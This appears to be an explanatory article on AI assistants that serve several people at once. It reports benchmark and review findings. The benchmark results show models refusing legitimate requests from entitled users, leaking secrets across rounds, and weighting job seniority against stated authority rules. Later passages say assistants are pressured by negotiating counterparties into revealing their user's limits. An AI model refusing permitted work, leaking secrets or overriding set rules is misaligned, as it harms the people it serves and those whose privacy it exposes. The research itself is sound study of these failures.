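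The models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, while GLM-5.3's fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%. To check whether the competing requests caused the drop, the researchers showed four older models only the requests from the user with the most authority. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B improved by 5.8 and 11.0 points, GPT-5.2 hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse by 7.1 points. For some models, the instructions in the scenarios where users disagreed may just have been harder to carry out.

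The models also differed in how they handled secrets. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed any, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to the information. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful but revealed more secrets. Its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a test that stopped after the first round would have missed most of the leaks.

The presence of other people in a conversation can make a model better or worse at keeping secrets. When the researchers removed everyone except the person asking, GPT-5.2's privacy score fell from 100 to 68.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 78.3 to 89.6. All four models tested this way became more helpful to authorised users when alone with them. GPT-5.2's helpfulness score rose from 60.3 to 99.5, which suggests that attackers' presence had made it refuse many legitimate requests.

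Meetings were hard mainly because the models had to keep track of several people. When the researchers kept the same calendars but had a single organiser answer for everybody, success rose by 15 to 32 points in the same four models, and GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 94.4% when people's availability was clear from the start. The absolute scores also depend on which language model plays the users. When a weaker one did, success in arranging meetings fell by 3 to 28 points.

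In the researchers' general model, the assistant maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, subject to rules about who may overrule whom and who may see what. The researchers set the weights and rules for each task in advance. In the first task, the person with more authority always overrules the others. In the second, a list specifies who may see each secret. In the third, everyone has equal weight, but the meeting must suit all required attendees.

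Muses-Bench therefore tests whether a model follows a stated policy. It doesn't test whether the model can infer how much each person wants something and find a good compromise, which the researchers leave to future work. A model with a perfect score could still fail to help the three flatmates who want different temperatures, because nobody has told it whose comfort comes first.

Models don't always follow a stated policy either. In one version of the first task, junior employees often had the highest authority, and the instructions said that authority depended on who owned the task, not on job title. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points in this version and seems to have given some weight to seniority despite the instructions. The other three models were unaffected. In an office, an assistant that made this mistake could side with a manager on a decision that belongs to an intern.

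### From shared statements to shared plans

Some earlier systems did infer what each person wanted and combine the results. In 2022, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described one in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. People wrote their opinions on political and moral questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model then drafted several statements that the group might agree on. A second model predicted how each person would rate each draft, and a welfare function, such as the sum of the ratings, combined these predictions into a group score. As with the hotel drinks, changing the welfare function can change which statement scores highest, and adding up ratings assumes that a 6 means the same to everyone.

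Its successor, the Habermas Machine (2024), lets people criticise the chosen statement and then revises it. It predicts how each person would rank the drafts and combines the rankings with a voting method, so it doesn't need a common scale. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, participants tended to prefer its statements to those written by human mediators. But a statement that everyone can accept is easier to produce than a decision. For example, two people can both endorse "we should keep the flat comfortable and avoid waste" even if one wants the thermostat at 20 degrees and the other wants it at 24.

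More recent work asks assistants to produce plans for people to follow. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were designed for one person but involve others. One of these studies, GroupTravelBench, tests agents that plan trips for several people. The agents learned only some of the travellers' preferences, broke some of the group's constraints and produced plans that suited some people much better than others. In another study, an assistant that combined several people's preferences sometimes missed their rules and settled conflicts inconsistently.

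Chen and colleagues found no system in these studies that could reliably turn several people's preferences and negotiated constraints into a workable and fair plan. Language models can already ask people what they want and predict which options they will like, and social choice theory supplies rules for combining the answers. The difficulty is applying each person's wishes every time the plan changes. If a hotel turns out to be full, an assistant that no longer accounts for one person's need for a lift may choose a replacement with only stairs.

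Some people who used shared assistants wanted to see which preferences the assistant had considered, which it had left out and how it had resolved disagreements. That information would help them notice when the assistant had simply followed whoever wrote the most messages.

Companies already offer assistants to groups, such as Google's CC agent, which can serve up to six people. Muses-Bench tests language models through ordinary chat interfaces, so its scores don't show how a product like CC settles a disagreement between family members. A buyer would need to know whose instruction the assistant follows when members disagree, whether it tells the others, and what each member can learn about the others.

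### People who never asked for an assistant

An assistant can also affect people who don't use it. If the guest's brother emails her about his divorce, her assistant can read the email without his consent. Chen and colleagues describe research in which assistants combined scattered details from one person's messages, emails and calendar to infer sensitive facts about relatives and friends. Microphones and cameras create a similar problem because they record whoever is nearby. A bystander's voice can also change a request if the assistant mistakes it for the user's.

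People who knowingly share an assistant can be harmed as well. Some people who shared an account to save money deleted their histories or left out sensitive details because the others could read them. Private questions about a quarrel sometimes came up later in an argument with the other person involved. In families, parents inspected what their children had asked. An assistant also can't learn what people want if they are afraid to mention it. If it fails to tell its users apart, it can give one person recommendations based on another's history.

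Other harms occur when an assistant deals with outsiders on its user's behalf. In some studies, the other side in a negotiation pressured the assistant into revealing its user's limits or making concessions. For example, if the guest is prepared to pay up to £500 for a used sofa, her assistant can harm her by telling the seller. One tested remedy is to instruct the assistant to put its user's interests and private information first, but this can make it refuse reasonable requests from the other side.

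The review counts 118 risks. Researchers had built or tested a remedy for 32, only suggested one for 70, and offered none for the other 16. These counts reflect what researchers have studied, not how often people are harmed, and 24 of the risks are supported only by argument. More than half of the 58 studies were preprints. The search was also limited to studies that described harms, so the review can't show whether sharing an assistant does more harm than good.

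Tested remedies include separate memories for each recognised speaker and filters that remove bystanders' voices before the assistant processes a recording. Chen and colleagues suggest that assistants should also keep track of which person each preference or instruction belongs to, even after summarising it or combining it with other information. This would help an assistant avoid telling one flatmate's secrets to another, or treating one person's wishes as everybody's. But the assistant would also have to store more information about each person, including visitors who spoke in the room only once.
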